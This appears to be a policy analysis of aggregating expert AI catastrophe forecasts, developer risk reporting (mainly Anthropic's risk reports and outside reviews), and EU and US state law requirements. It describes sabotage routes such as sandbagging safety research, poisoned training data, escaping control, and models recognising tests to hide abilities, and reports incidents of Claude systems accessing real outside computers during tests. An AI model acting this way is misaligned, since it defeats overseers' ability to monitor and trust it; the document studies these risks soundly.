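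Dempster's figure is lower than either expert's because both experts think a catastrophe is unlikely and the rule treats them as independent sources. Independence is hard to justify for people who have read the same arguments. The result also depends heavily on how much ignorance the analyst assumes. With the last two triplets in the table, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.07% and a Plausibility of 50%.

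Lohn's formula for converting a triplet to a probability, C/(C + N), works for the die, where there is evidence on both sides, but fails when all the evidence is on one side. An expert who is 20% certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about the rest has the triplet [0.2, 0, 0.8], which the formula converts to 100%. Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can give strange results and that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to estimate as probabilities. Even so, asking experts separately about the evidence for and against a catastrophe would show whether a forecast of 25% comes from evidence or from ignorance.

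### The case against using these probabilities in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. Another is to calculate from a reliable theory, as scientists can for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, which a sceptic has no reason to accept unless the forecaster has a relevant track record.

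They also argue that a track record could not reveal exaggerated estimates of rare risks. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a forecast below 1%, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better under a common logarithmic scoring method. Under the Brier score, another common method, it would take about a trillion. The logarithmic method heavily penalizes underestimates, with an infinite penalty for a forecast of zero if the event happens, so forecasters who are unsure have a reason to report a higher figure.

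Pooling would not remove a bias that most of the panel shares. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a number based on a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide one. They are more open to forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because we can check these and learn who is good at making them.

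They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, so governments should check that their policies would help in that case too. This objection is fair, because a policy that looks good if the risk is 0.1% may be badly inadequate if it is 25%, and someone who rejects all the estimates has no basis for ruling out the higher one.

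Choosing a policy that works well at both 0.1% and 25% requires no pooling rule, but some decisions have no such option. The developer in the earlier example should delay an AI system if the probability of danger is above 18.2%. The linear pool and the geometric mean of odds are both below that threshold, so they favour release, while the maximum favours delay. If releasing a dangerous system would cause a loss of 1,000 units instead of 100, the threshold falls to 2.0%. The linear pool then also favours delay, and only the geometric mean, at 1.79%, favours release. The developer must either release or delay the system even if it refuses to choose a number.

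## How AI developers report catastrophic risk

AI developers must decide whether to release systems while forecasts of catastrophic risk differ by a factor of 250, but they rarely publish a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic grades the risk in words. OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly report whether a system has reached a defined level of ability. Readers cannot tell from either format whether the developer averaged over models of the world or took the worst case.

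### Anthropic's verbal grades

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that an AI system, acting on its own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It focuses on Claude Opus 4 and judges this risk "very low, but not fully negligible". It gives no numerical estimate, and stresses that it is describing the existing risk, not arguing that the risk met a limit set in advance.

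Anthropic (2026) has since said that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the company's voluntary safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), don't require these reports to include a probability, and Anthropic still grades risk in words.

| Date | AI system | Grade for sabotage or misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
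| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous AI models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen, but its grade still began with "very low", so a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tripled.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also graded three other threats. It rated automated research "very low", familiar kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and new kinds "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The last grade reports the uncertainty separately, without adjusting the estimate for it. Six months later, Anthropic did change a grade because of uncertainty.

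Verbal grades such as "very low" are hard to add up. The February report lists eight ways an AI system could commit sabotage, including deliberately weak work on safety research, hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for later systems, and escape from Anthropic's control. If "very low" meant below 0.1%, each of the eight could have a risk of 0.05% and be graded "very low", while their combined risk would be about 0.4%.

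The definition of sabotage also obscures part of the dispute about AI risk. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could greatly raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by half or more. An increase of half would raise the sceptics' forecast from 0.1% to 0.15% and the concerned group's from 25% to 37.5%. Suppose both groups agree that such sabotage has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, so that both could sign a report calling the chance "very low". The sceptics would then expect it to add 0.00005 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while the concerned group would expect 0.0125 points, or 250 times as much.

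### The terms behind the August grade

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards, and counts only harm from *misaligned* computations. A computation is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

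The total is a sum of three parts: harm from misalignment that arises naturally and acts through the eight routes, harm from natural misalignment through any other route, and harm from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose. Anthropic divides the first part by kind of misalignment, and treats each kind as a product:

harm = (probability that it exists) × (expected harm if it exists) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop).

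*Pervasive* misalignment appears across a wide range of inputs, and *context-dependent* misalignment appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it exist? | Expected harm | Will safeguards stop the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate grade | Somewhat likely |
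| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Graded together with harm | Low | Likely |

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, calls the formula an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so all the risk of error lies in the judgements that fill it in.

Most of those judgements depend on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its AI systems are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*. A system with such capabilities could deliberately undermine oversight without leaving signs Anthropic would notice. If the systems lack this ability, the absence of signs is good evidence that nothing is wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

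The terms in the product are therefore not independent, so grading them one at a time can understate the risk. In the next table, which uses invented figures, Claim 1 has a 5% chance of being false.

| | Pervasive misalignment exists | Safeguards fail to stop it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 is true | 0.5% | 30% | 0.15% |
| Claim 1 is false | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Weighted average | 1.5% | 33% | 1.04% |

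Multiplying the two averages, 1.5% and 33%, gives 0.49%, less than half the correct 1.04%. About 86% of the correct figure comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false. The worst case over the two models, 18%, appears in neither average.

The same dependence affects how Anthropic combines evidence. Four arguments support its judgement that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". On its own, Anthropic's experience with earlier systems makes such misalignment "unlikely", as do its alignment tests. Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of the real training process each make it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose such misalignment would get past each of the two stronger arguments 20% of the time and each of the two weaker ones 30% of the time. If the arguments failed independently, it would get past all four only 0.36% of the time. But an AI system with strong covert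 capabilities might defeat all four at once. If there were a 5% chance of that, the chance of getting past all four would be at least 5%.

Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, which in practice gives little weight to routes outside the eight listed. thezvi disagrees, because Anthropic knew the eight routes when it designed its safeguards. Success against those eight would be stronger evidence about unlisted routes if they had been a held-out test that nobody had prepared for.

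The causes that count toward the grade have also changed. Anthropic's February description of sabotage included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but thezvi reads the August definition of misalignment as excluding honest mistakes. On that reading, the higher August grade covers a narrower set of causes.

### Why the grade rose

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its risk grade from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a grade of "very low", a claim that thezvi quotes and strongly disputes. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic moved to "low" out of caution because it had become more uncertain.

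Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computers during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic disclosed three cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and was in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic therefore did not know about this case when it published its February report on that system.

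The August change could mean that Anthropic gave more weight to a model in which its arguments fail, or that it kept its weights and moved its figure towards the worst case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.05% if the arguments hold and 2% if they fail, and that "very low" means below 0.1% and "low" means 0.1% to 1%. The third row below reserves some weight for the worst model, using the contaminated prior from the section on minimax theorems.

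| Method | Chance that the arguments fail | Extra weight on the worst case | Figure | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average before the incidents | 1% | None | 0.07% | Very low |
| Average with more weight on failure | 10% | None | 0.25% | Low |
| Same weights, but more caution | 1% | 10% | 0.26% | Low |
| Full worst case | Not used | All | 2% | Above low |

Anthropic's stated reason fits better with giving the worse model more weight than with acting purely out of caution. The incidents are evidence about whether its tests and monitoring catch misbehaviour, so a Bayesian would raise the probability that the arguments fail. The estimate based on those arguments would still be 0.05%, which explains how they could "still support" the old grade. Anthropic could have changed the grade purely out of caution without any incidents. It may have done some of both, and the published grade is the same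 either way.

A full worst case does not fit a grade of "low", because much of the reasoning behind that grade would fail if Claim 1 were false.

A simpler explanation is that Claim 8 alone puts the overall risk at "low" or above, as thezvi points out. Claim 8 grades the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of the risks it sums. If so, the incidents made no difference to the final grade. Anthropic could avoid the inconsistency by applying "very low" only to natural misalignment through the eight routes, but a reader who sees one overall grade can't know that.

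thezvi would be inclined to call the risk "medium", and notes that no strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium". Two people can therefore disagree about the grade while agreeing about the probability, or the reverse.

### What an outside reviewer adds

Under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on each Risk Report. The company also asks outside reviewers whether the report contains enough information, how strong the reasoning is, and where they disagree. The non-profit METR has done most of the reviewing.

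In May 2026, METR reviewed the February section on automated research, in which Anthropic had graded the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as "very low". METR found these problems:

- Anthropic relied on a survey of how its staff used the AI system, and the survey was small, with coarse answer options and questionable framing. Earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions with poor calibration.
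- Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

The survey's size matters because a small sample can't rule out a minority view. If all 20 people in a survey said that an AI system could not replace them, up to 14% of a large workforce could think it could, at 95% confidence.

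METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the "very low" grade if it had only the evidence in the original report. It agreed with the grade because its own tests later suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in any key field, and because nobody had publicly reported that it had. Such later evidence can support the grade in May, but it could not have justified relying on the grade in February.

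An average of Anthropic employees' opinions would have missed most of this, because averaging can't fix a badly framed question or add a model that everyone has left out. METR enlarged the set of models by pointing to partial automation. In a March review of a separate report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of how long a software task the system could complete, along with non-public evidence from Anthropic.

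Preparing material for a reviewer can also uncover problems. While assembling files to share with METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its July search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other case as serious as the four.

The value of a review depends on what the reviewers can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For a November review of the section on automated research, Anthropic also gave METR extensive non-public data, and METR had the right to disclose whether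 Anthropic had used its power to redact.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. But the two disagree about Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR thinks it plausible that the company's AI systems had already crossed it by 15 July, the last day the August report covers.

### Reporting by threshold

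Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its AI systems could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms normally make AI training nine times as effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective.

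The second condition sets different standards for the rate of progress and its cause. Anthropic must estimate the rate, which calls for a single best figure. For the cause, a plausible link to automation is enough. This part is close to a worst-case rule, because one credible model in which automation is responsible can satisfy it whatever the other models imply.

Crossing the threshold would not itself be a catastrophe. According to thezvi's account of the August report, Anthropic is most concerned about a runaway process that makes AI training between a thousand and ten billion times as effective within a year. Anthropic regards a doubling as a possible early warning of this. This is why METR could suspect that the threshold had been crossed and still call the risk low.

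The numbers in this part of the report are test scores, not probabilities of harm. In an internal test, "Model 2" found the cause of 62.8% of a set of research problems that Anthropic had already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate that an AI system could fully replace its researchers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of ability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A High system could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a Critical system could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High system before release, and for a Critical system during development too. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it.

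The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines *critical capability levels*, at which an AI system without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind also sets an earlier alert threshold, intended to warn it before a system reaches a critical level. Before releasing a system that has reached a critical level, DeepMind reviews a written argument that the safeguards are adequate. The alert threshold allows for error in measuring capabilities, but not for the possibility that DeepMind has misjudged which capabilities are dangerous.

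Developers are usually uncertain whether a system has reached a threshold, and some have acted as if it had. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was slowing work on its Astra system because it could not rule out a critical ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded by 1 September that Astra crossed the critical threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its research threshold, but it published a sabotage report anyway because this was increasingly hard to establish with confidence.

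A developer that follows the rule "act unless you can rule it out" uses the worst case over plausible models of what its AI system can do. The developer doesn't have to assign a precise probability to each model, but it still has to choose a cutoff for ruling models out, similar to a credibility threshold for experts' forecasts.

### Worst case over use, worst case over models

Developers often describe tests under adverse conditions as worst-case tests. The testers may remove safeguards, give the AI system extra tools, or hire people to trick it into giving help it is meant to refuse. They look for the most harmful use of one system and interpret the results under one model of how that system behaves.

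R(θ, u) denotes the risk, under model θ, of using the AI system in way u. An adverse test tries to find the highest risk over u for a fixed θ. The worst-case risk discussed elsewhere in this report instead fixes the use and takes the highest risk over θ, which can give a very different figure.

| Model of the AI system | Ordinary use | Worst use |
|---|---|---|
| It behaves in tests as it does elsewhere | 0.01% | 1% |
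| It recognises tests and hides its abilities | 5% | 20% |

A tester who assumes the first model and searches every use will report a risk of 1%. Under the second model, even ordinary use carries a risk of 5%. Harsher tests would not remove this difference, because a system that recognises tests can behave well in all of them. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report and accepts that its AI systems may recognise tests more often than it believes.

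The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, the AI system took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's July search had found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The AI systems and tests differed, so one rate cannot be used to estimate the other, and neither is the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the institute's transcripts when it published its August grade.

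A thorough search over uses can still rest on a false assumption. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its AI systems from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it pays outsiders to look for ways around them. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026, the filters did not run on chats with contractors. No attack on the filters could have exposed this, because the attackers assumed the filters were on, as did Anthropic in its risk assessment. thezvi notes that Anthropic reclassified the February risk from "very low" to "low" in its August section on these weapons.

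### What readers cannot recover

To check a developer's figure against an average or a worst case, a reader would need the set of plausible risk models, the prior weight on each and the highest credible risk.

| Format | Model set | Weights | Highest credible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verbal grade | Partly, if the report lists routes to harm | No | No |
| August's graded terms | Partly: kinds of misalignment and the claims about them | Only as words such as "unlikely" | No |
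| Capability threshold | No | No | No |
| Test under adverse conditions | One model, usually unstated | Not used | Only over the uses tested |

A single verbal grade leaves even the risk measure unclear. "Low" might describe a probability, an expected loss, or a probability raised for caution. A regulator could not apply a 1% limit to any of the documents in the table.

Two AI systems that have both reached a critical capability threshold may carry very different risks, depending on their safeguards and on who wants to misuse them. A developer can also report that a system is below the threshold without considering any risk model in which a less capable system causes a catastrophe.

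Anthropic's August report comes closest to supplying the missing figure, because it states the assumption that most of its reasoning depends on, which is that Anthropic's AI systems lack strong covert capabilities. Anthropic could add the probability that this assumption is false and the risk if it is. With the invented figures used earlier, these would be 5% and 18%. Readers who think 5% is too low could then substitute their own probability, and readers who want a worst case could use the 18% directly.

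## What laws and official codes ask for

The EU's Code of Practice and new laws in California, New York and Illinois all deal with catastrophic AI risk, but none requires a developer to choose between an average and a worst-case estimate, or to disclose which it used. The EU Code requires an estimate of both probability and severity but allows developers to give it in words rather than numbers. The three state laws set a level of severity and require developers to summarise their risk assessments, but not to state a probability.

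### Probability and severity in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act puts extra binding duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 as a voluntary way to meet those duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

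The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers risk estimation. A developer who signs up to it agrees to these steps:

1. Write scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2). Four risks are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. Model the pathways by which each risk could lead to harm (Measure 3.3).
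3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).
4. Apply acceptance criteria that the developer has written itself, with a safety margin (Measure 4.1).
5. Proceed only if the risks are acceptable (Measure 4.2).

"Risk modelling" in the Code means working out routes to harm, and a single probability distribution can cover many routes. A developer could study twenty of them while assuming that its tests reveal everything its AI system can do. Measure 3.3 doesn't expressly require another set of probabilities for the case where the tests miss something, but it does require state-of-the-art methods, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. The AI Office could therefore argue that a serious assessment must include alternative probability models.

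The estimate can be a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or any other adequate form. The Code's examples range from the single word "moderate" to a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. A developer could use the percentage range to report 0.1% to 25%, but the same format could also express the margin of error around one average. Verbal estimates give less information. One example is "probability: unlikely", and on the scale that UK intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%. A developer using that scale could truthfully describe the harm as "unlikely" even under the pessimistic model.

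CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the next step as comparing the risk estimates with the acceptance criteria. But for the four compulsory risks, the criteria must be tiers based on what the AI system can do, and a limit on estimated risk is optional. A developer that uses only capability tiers has no limit to compare with a figure such as 12.55%. The developer must take the estimate into account and judge the overall risk as well as each separate one, but the Code has no rule for doing either.

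The Code is stricter about uncertainty over dates than about uncertainty over harm. Developers must forecast when their systems will reach the next capability tier and justify the forecast, including its assumptions and uncertainties, for which they may use probability distributions and surveys. For the probability of harm, the report to the AI Office must include a justification, but the only uncertainties it must expressly explain are those about how people will use the AI system and build it into products.

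The same report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would fail. This requirement comes closest to making a developer disclose a pessimistic model. Anthropic, for example, would presumably have to list the possibility that its systems have strong covert capabilities, but not how likely that is or how large the risk would then be.

Expert disagreement gets little attention, and expert panels are only one of several optional sources of information. Outside evaluators must normally test the AI system, and the developer must give the AI Office any available reports from them but doesn't have to endorse the contents. A dissenting view can therefore reach the AI Office without anyone averaging it with other views. If a developer can't find qualified evaluators, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

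The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the Code on who manages risk inside a company. One way to comply is to make an executive who doesn't also run research or product development responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, including risk assessments. This may mean that the person who most wants a release doesn't choose the prior, but it doesn't determine what the prior should be.

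### Does a safety margin move the estimate toward the worst case?

The margin in Measure 4.1 must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. The Code mentions tests that understate an AI system's abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and people getting around safeguards. It does not specify how large the margin must be.

Suppose a developer has the two models from earlier, which give risks of 0.1% and 25%, and a hypothetical limit of 5%. If it uses the optimistic model and doubles the result for safety, it gets 0.2%. It would need a safety factor above 50 to exceed the limit. This kind of margin allows for error within one model but does almost nothing to account for disagreement between models.

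The developer could instead reserve part of the weight for the worst model, as in the contaminated prior described earlier.

| Weight on the pessimistic model | No margin | 10% reserved for the worst model | 20% reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 2.59% | 5.08% |
| 10% | 2.59% | 4.83% | 7.07% |
| 20% | 5.08% | 7.07% | 9.06% |
| 50% | 12.55% | 13.80% | 15.04% |

With 20% reserved, every row exceeds the limit, including the one in which the developer is otherwise certain that the optimistic model is right. The margin then always leads to the same decision as the worst case, although the reported figure can be far below 25%. The threshold for this is a 19.7% reserve.

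Most developers will probably apply the margin to capability tiers, much like Google DeepMind's alert threshold. Such a margin doesn't help settle disputes between experts who agree about what an AI system can do but disagree about whether those abilities would lead to catastrophe.

The Code's preamble also refers to the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. The only stated consequence is that developers should extrapolate current trends when they identify risks. Precaution can therefore add a risk to the list of identified risks without raising the estimate for any risk already on it.

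### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 (unofficial copy in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Illinois passed SB 315, and its duty to publish a safety framework starts in 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

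All three define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that an advanced AI system will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the system must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
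- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The severity threshold treats 51 deaths and a billion deaths alike. The words "single incident" also exclude some pessimistic models. If AI systems gradually took over decisions until people could no longer run their own societies, perhaps no single incident would meet the definition.

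Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they set capability thresholds. When they release a new AI system, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. If an assessment ends in a verbal grade, a summary of that grade is enough. Developers must disclose how involved outside evaluators were, but they don't have to disclose what the evaluators concluded or whether they disagreed.

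The differences between the state laws hardly affect risk estimation. New York's amended RAISE Act, in the State Senate's text, requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail", a phrase that California's law lacks. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, but a grade of "low" can be machine-readable as easily as a probability can.

| | EU Code | The three state laws |
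|---|---|---|
| Probability | Developer must estimate it, in words or numbers | No duty to estimate it |
| Severity | Developer must estimate it | Fixed threshold |
| Uncertainty | Safety margin, and conditions under which the case for release fails | No specific duty |
| Expert disagreement | Outside evaluators' reports go to the AI Office | Only the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), only Illinois requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The Illinois auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. However, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier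 AI* explains that the audit tests whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. An auditor who thinks the developer's prior is absurd therefore has no clear duty to report it.

### "Foreseeable", "material" and "reasonable"

An earlier version of New York's law used a stricter test, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If "probable" means more likely than not, even a 25% risk would fail that test. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law adopted California's definition, which sets no such minimum probability.

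Harm is usually "foreseeable" if a reasonable person could anticipate it. After years of published warnings, a developer would struggle to call an AI catastrophe unforeseeable. The word therefore helps determine which kinds of harm count, but not which probabilities of those harms a developer must consider.

The term "material" comes closer to a cutoff. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Courts may not read the AI laws the same way. If they do, a 0.1% chance of a million deaths is 1,000 expected deaths and a 25% chance is 250,000, and both look material. Weighing probability and magnitude together resembles calculating an expected loss, so it requires a probability. The court did not have to decide what to do when experts' probabilities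 differ by a factor of 250.

The word "reasonable" matters most in the rule against misleading statements. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that reports a carefully argued average probably qualifies for the exemption, but one that reports only 0.1% while its own files contain a credible model putting the risk at 25% has a much weaker claim to it. The reasonableness requirement may therefore rule out some extreme priors, but it leaves a wide choice among the rest.

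The EU Code's preamble has the wording closest to a worst-case rule. It says developers will often need state-of-the-art methods to assess a risk unless they can "conclusively" rule it out with simpler ones. A developer can't do that if there is a plausible model in which the risk is 25%, however little weight that model has. But this affects only how thorough the assessment must be, not whether the developer may release the system.

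### Filing two models against a 5% limit

Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release an AI system if the probability of catastrophe is above 5%, a threshold no law requires. The developer's two models give probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, so the weighted average is below the threshold if the pessimistic model has less than 19.7% weight. The table shows which statements the developer could truthfully file under each method.

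| Statement | Worst case | Average, 10% weight on the pessimistic model | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our risk figure is below 5%" | False (25%) | True (2.59%) | False (12.55%) |
| "Every model we find plausible puts the risk below 5%" | False | False | False |
| "One of our models puts the risk at 0.1%" | True | True | True |
| "Our models range from 0.1% to 25%" | True | True | True |

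The statement about 0.1% is true under every method but would mislead almost any reader on its own. "Our risk figure is below 5%" is a bigger problem, because it is true for one developer and false for another with the same models and evidence.

If the framework doesn't specify a method, the developer can calculate all three figures and file the one that passes. An Illinois auditor might find the 25% model in the developer's files and still have to conclude that the developer kept its promise. If the framework specifies the worst-case figure, releasing the system would break the promise, and the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. None of the three state laws sets a level of risk above which release is illegal, so a developer who writes a vaguer framework takes less legal risk.

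Under the EU Code, the developer must also add a safety margin. With 10% weight on the pessimistic model, reserving another 10% for the worst model gives 4.83%, which still passes. Reserving 20% gives 7.07%, which fails. The AI Office would need to see how the developer chose both the prior and the margin.

A very short filing could let an auditor see the difference: "Our models put the risk at 0.1% and 25%. We gave the second a weight of 10%, so the average is 2.59%. We apply our limit to the average." With two models, an auditor could work out the weight from the other figures, since (2.59 − 0.1)/(25 − 0.1) is 10%. With three or more, many priors could give the same average, so the developer would have to state the weights.

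The filing should also give the date the developer fixed the weights. A developer who already knows that 19.7% is the tipping point can easily find reasons for choosing 15%. If the framework contained the weights and the rule before the assessment began, an auditor could check the result against them.

### Official assessments that do not average

The UK government's *National Risk Register* describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk it assesses. This is the worst plausible version of the event, after officials have set aside highly unlikely variations. The scenario is meant for planning and is not a forecast. Officials then rate its impact and likelihood, each on a five-point scale.

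The method therefore uses something like a worst case for severity but a single rating for likelihood. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. If the two models estimated the likelihood of one such scenario, the optimistic model would put it in the lowest band. An average with 10% weight on the pessimistic model would put it in the middle band, and equal weights would put it in the second highest. Officials would still need a way to combine the models before placing the scenario on the chart.

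The word "reasonable" excludes some outcomes, much as a credibility threshold excludes some models. This can lead to serious underestimates. In the 2017 edition of the register, the scenario for a new infectious disease other than pandemic flu had up to 100 deaths, and Covid-19 later killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. In *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. The 2023 edition treated AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem outside the chart, so it had no comparable rating for an AI catastrophe.

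The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes disagreement in words. It says that experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control vary widely, and it does not pool them into one probability. It also treats a slowdown, steady progress and rapid acceleration in AI as all plausible up to 2030, but gives them no weights, so a reader can look for the worst of them but can't average them. A developer that reported its two models this way would disclose the disagreement, but would still have to say whether the 5% limit applied to the highest figure or to an average.

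## What nuclear, climate and insurance practice shows

Nuclear regulators, climate economists, bank supervisors and insurers have had to decide what to do when credible models give different risk estimates. For earthquakes at nuclear plants, US practice is mainly to average the models. But experts first remove the models they consider indefensible, which can affect the result as much as the averaging does.

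### Logic trees

A seismic hazard study estimates how often the shaking at a site will exceed a given level. It needs a source model, which describes where earthquakes start and how often, and a ground-motion model, which describes how strongly each one shakes the site. Experts disagree about both, so since the 1980s analysts have combined the rival versions in a *logic tree*. Each fork in the tree is a disputed question, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. A path through the tree is one complete model, and multiplying the weights along the path gives that model's prior weight. *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, by Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, includes an Italian example in which five models of earthquake rates and three of ground motion give 15 paths.

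The *mean hazard* is the weighted average of the frequencies from all the paths. A *percentile* depends on how those frequencies rank. The 95th percentile is the lowest frequency for which the paths at or below it have at least 95% of the total weight.

Suppose a small tree has three paths, each with a different estimate of how often shaking will exceed a plant's design level. The estimated number of times per million years is 1 on path A, 10 on path B and 1,000 on path C. Path A has 60% of the weight, and B and C share the remaining 40%.

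| Weight on C | Median | 95th percentile | Mean | Highest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
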